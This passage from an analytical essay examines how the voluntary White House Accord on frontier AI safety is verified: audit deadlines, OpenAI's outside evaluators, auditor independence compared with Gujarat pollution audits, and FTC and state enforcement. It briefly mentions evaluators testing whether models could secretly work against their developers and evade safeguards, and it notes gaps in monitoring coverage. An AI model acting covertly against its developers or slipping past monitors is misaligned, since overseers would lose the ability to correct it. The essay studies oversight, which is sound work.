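The original text of the White House Accord set no dates for its four layers of checks. In December 2026 the six signatories agreed to several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

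- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

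The Accord's signatories set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Auditors could start a month before the minimum standards exist, and may then have to judge each company by the company's own standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

OpenAI had already made some arrangements. In November it announced agreements with four outside evaluators and said that they supported its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

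- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

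Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, and can question the staff responsible. This access is unusually deep, since most outside assessments rely on public information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). OpenAI announced the agreements in the same week that California sued it over safety failures, so it had reasons besides the Accord to invite outside evaluators.

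The US government can also examine models if developers agree. Under an order President Trump signed in June 2026, companies may give officials access to frontier models for 30 days before release so that officials can check them for cybersecurity threats (Atlantic Council, *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, 2026). Because the period begins before a public release, it's unclear whether a model that a company keeps for its own use would qualify.

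*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more demanding system in which outside auditors would continually check developers' claims about safety and security, using confidential information. Each audit would have an "AI Assurance Level" to make clear what readers must assume to trust its conclusions. For example, an audit based on documents the company selected would require more trust than one in which auditors could search the records themselves.

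Insurers could also check developers. They have to pay when something goes wrong, so they have a reason to be rigorous that ordinary auditors lack. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends requiring major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they jointly own, so that insurers cannot compete by being lenient.

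### Applying the lessons of environmental audits

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more truthfully when plants no longer chose or paid them and engineers repeated some of their readings. The Accord includes few of these protections.

| Question | Gujarat's reformed audits | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The researchers, at random | Not specified in the original text; in December each company agreed to "hire" one |
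| Who pays? | A central fund, at a flat rate | Not specified, but presumably the company |
| Who re-checks the work? | Engineering colleges | Not specified |
| Who sees the report? | The pollution regulator | An independent committee of the company's board; publication is optional |

Under the Accord, an outsider should assess the controls and an independent board committee should receive the results, but the Accord doesn't define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an auditor could assess controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave major risks out of its report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in standards that favour accredited firms, but the Gujarat results support her concern about independence.

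The concern could apply to an evaluator such as Goodfire, which would partly be judging its own work if it helped OpenAI fix a model and later audited it. New California laws forbid this in some audits. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors will have to register with the state from 2029. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months.

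These rules cover audits needed for compliance with state law, so an audit done only for the Accord might fall outside them. They also don't clearly prevent a company from choosing and paying its auditor. The signatories could prevent this by paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random. Auditors then couldn't win business by being lenient, although with only six companies and few qualified auditors, each auditor might soon have worked for several of the companies.

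Financial auditing relies more on re-checking auditors' work. Companies in the United States hire their own auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has no equivalent under the Accord, inspects the audit firms and publishes its observations. Each year it reviews 50 to 60 audits, chosen by risk, at each of the four largest firms, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*.

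Some AI tests may be easier to re-check than pollution measurements. The Gujarat engineers had to return within a couple of weeks, and a plant's emissions could have changed in that time. An AI developer can save the exact version of a model that the first auditor tested and let a second auditor repeat the test months later. To check how managers responded to a warning, however, the second auditor would have to rely on records and interviews.

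The Accord's audit reports also go to each company's directors, who can delay a dangerous model but have mixed incentives because they are responsible for the company's commercial success. National Law Review notes that the Accord does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. If companies keep the reports private, the public will have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the results.

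Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, is a further warning because its auditors checked management systems rather than emissions. Under the Accord, auditors assess whether controls work "as intended", which is better than checking paperwork but still depends on what the company intended. If a company intended to monitor only 1 per cent of its agents' actions, an auditor could confirm that it did so without assessing whether 1 per cent was enough.

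### What follows a broken promise

The Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promises could still lose customers and staff, but only if they found out and cared.

A public promise can also create legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It generally has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable people and affect their choices. A company that advertised a safety test it had never run would be an obvious target. Deception would be much harder to prove in a statement about what companies "should" do.

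In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations and wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The investigation doesn't mean either company broke the law.

The FTC's investigation also covers METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). If outside evaluators come to expect legal trouble from working with AI companies, fewer may be willing to do it.

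The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines with the companies. He therefore has some influence over both the voluntary scheme and the agency most able to punish misleading claims about it. He could threaten FTC action to make companies keep their word, or he might hesitate because a case could embarrass the administration, which promoted the scheme.

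State governments can act separately. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. California filed its own suit in November. Its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. These suits arose from safety failures rather than breaches of the Accord, but they could make companies more careful about what they tell the public. California can also fine companies under SB 53 for failing to follow their published frameworks.

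A penalty deters a company only if someone is likely enough to discover the breach. Suppose keeping a promise would delay a product and cost $50 million, while getting caught breaking it would cost $200 million in lost business and legal claims. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, breaking the promise has an expected cost of $20 million, so a company that cared only about profit would break it. If verification raised the chance to 40 per cent, the expected cost would be $80 million and the company would keep the promise. A single SB 53 fine, which cannot exceed $1 million, would make little difference in either case.

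### Whether legal risk deters companies from making promises

The company in this example could instead promise less, since it cannot be sued for breaking a promise it never made. Consumer law therefore tends to expose members of a voluntary scheme to more liability than companies that never joined, much as the institution in Han's model can punish players who break the agreement but not those who refused it.

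Companies facing similar risks over climate promises have been advised to be vague. Mondaq's *2026 Annual Report And Proxy Season*, a guide for companies and their lawyers, suggests that it may be prudent to describe climate initiatives as aspirations rather than commitments to specific results, unless a company is actively working towards a goal by a set date. Anthropic's thin legal framework under SB 53 fits this pattern, as does the Accord's promise to "aim to" hold board meetings.

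There is less evidence that legal risk stops companies from signing at all. The six companies signed the Accord after California passed its auditing laws and while the FTC investigation was under way. They agreed to more precise terms in December, after the subpoenas and the state lawsuits. But the most precise terms are also the easiest to meet. A company can meet a deadline for hiring an auditor without promising what the auditor will be able to see.

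Meta gave legal uncertainty as one reason for refusing to sign the EU Code, so the risk that a regulator could use an agreement against them may deter some companies from signing. Microsoft and Amazon have not explained why they stayed out of the Accord. With so few companies and agreements, we can't separate fear of verification from other reasons.

Some developers have asked for stricter checks than the Accord contains. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for rules requiring all American frontier developers to accept outside audits and permanent evaluators inside their companies. According to Nautilus, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and committed his company to having such evaluators, and Elon Musk voiced support.

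OpenAI also supported California's auditing laws, which the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The laws put fairly little burden on OpenAI, because they regulate auditors and don't require developers to be audited. Amodei's proposal would burden developers more, but their American competitors would bear the same burden. A company could sincerely want verification for everyone and still be reluctant to accept it alone.

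Industry has resisted even some voluntary checks. A draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days with each model. The president delayed signing it after industry objected, and the final version cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Companies may have worried more about slower releases than about what officials would find.

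Governments could offset the deterrent by rewarding companies that accept audits. Under one of California's new laws, an audit can help reduce a developer's liability for harm caused by AI, according to Mondaq. This resembles the sign-up rewards in Han's model. But if lenient audits gave companies the same protection as rigorous ones, companies would have even more reason to look for lenient auditors.

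### Starting with light verification

Supporters of starting with light verification can argue that it keeps more developers in the scheme. Coglianese and Nash point out that pollution programmes with demanding entry requirements often attract few firms. A single reckless AI developer outside an agreement could cause much more harm than a single polluter. AI auditing is also a young field without agreed methods, so strict rules written now might require the wrong tests. National Law Review suggests that a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests could stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

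A light scheme can become stricter. According to the Accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Desai points out that strict audits could be too expensive for smaller developers.

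The main argument against starting with light audits is that weak audits can be worse than none. Under Gujarat's ordinary system, auditors passed most plants that were breaking the limit, so their reports would have falsely reassured anyone who trusted them. A favourable report on an AI model could likewise persuade customers to give the model access to sensitive systems, or legislators that they need not act. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, summarised the Accord's message as "We agree not to be regulated", according to Nautilus.

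Weak arrangements may also be hard to change. Once auditors depend on developers for income, both have reason to oppose a system that assigns auditors at random. AI companies may build much more dangerous models in far less time than Responsible Care took to introduce outside certification.

Strict checking could also weaken motivation if staff came to see safety as paperwork, which some chemical companies feared would happen. Evaluators who help researchers find real flaws, as OpenAI's are supposed to, seem less likely to have this effect than auditors with a checklist.

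Starting with light requirements makes the most sense for penalties and technical standards, because nobody yet knows exactly what a good AI audit should measure. There is much less reason to go easy on auditors' independence, since the signatories could let someone else choose their auditors, pay them through a common fund and publish the scope of each audit without first agreeing on how to test a model. Some companies might leave the Accord rather than accept this, and losing even one frontier developer could seriously weaken it. But they have already agreed to admit auditors, so they would find it difficult to explain to customers why they refused only those they had not chosen.
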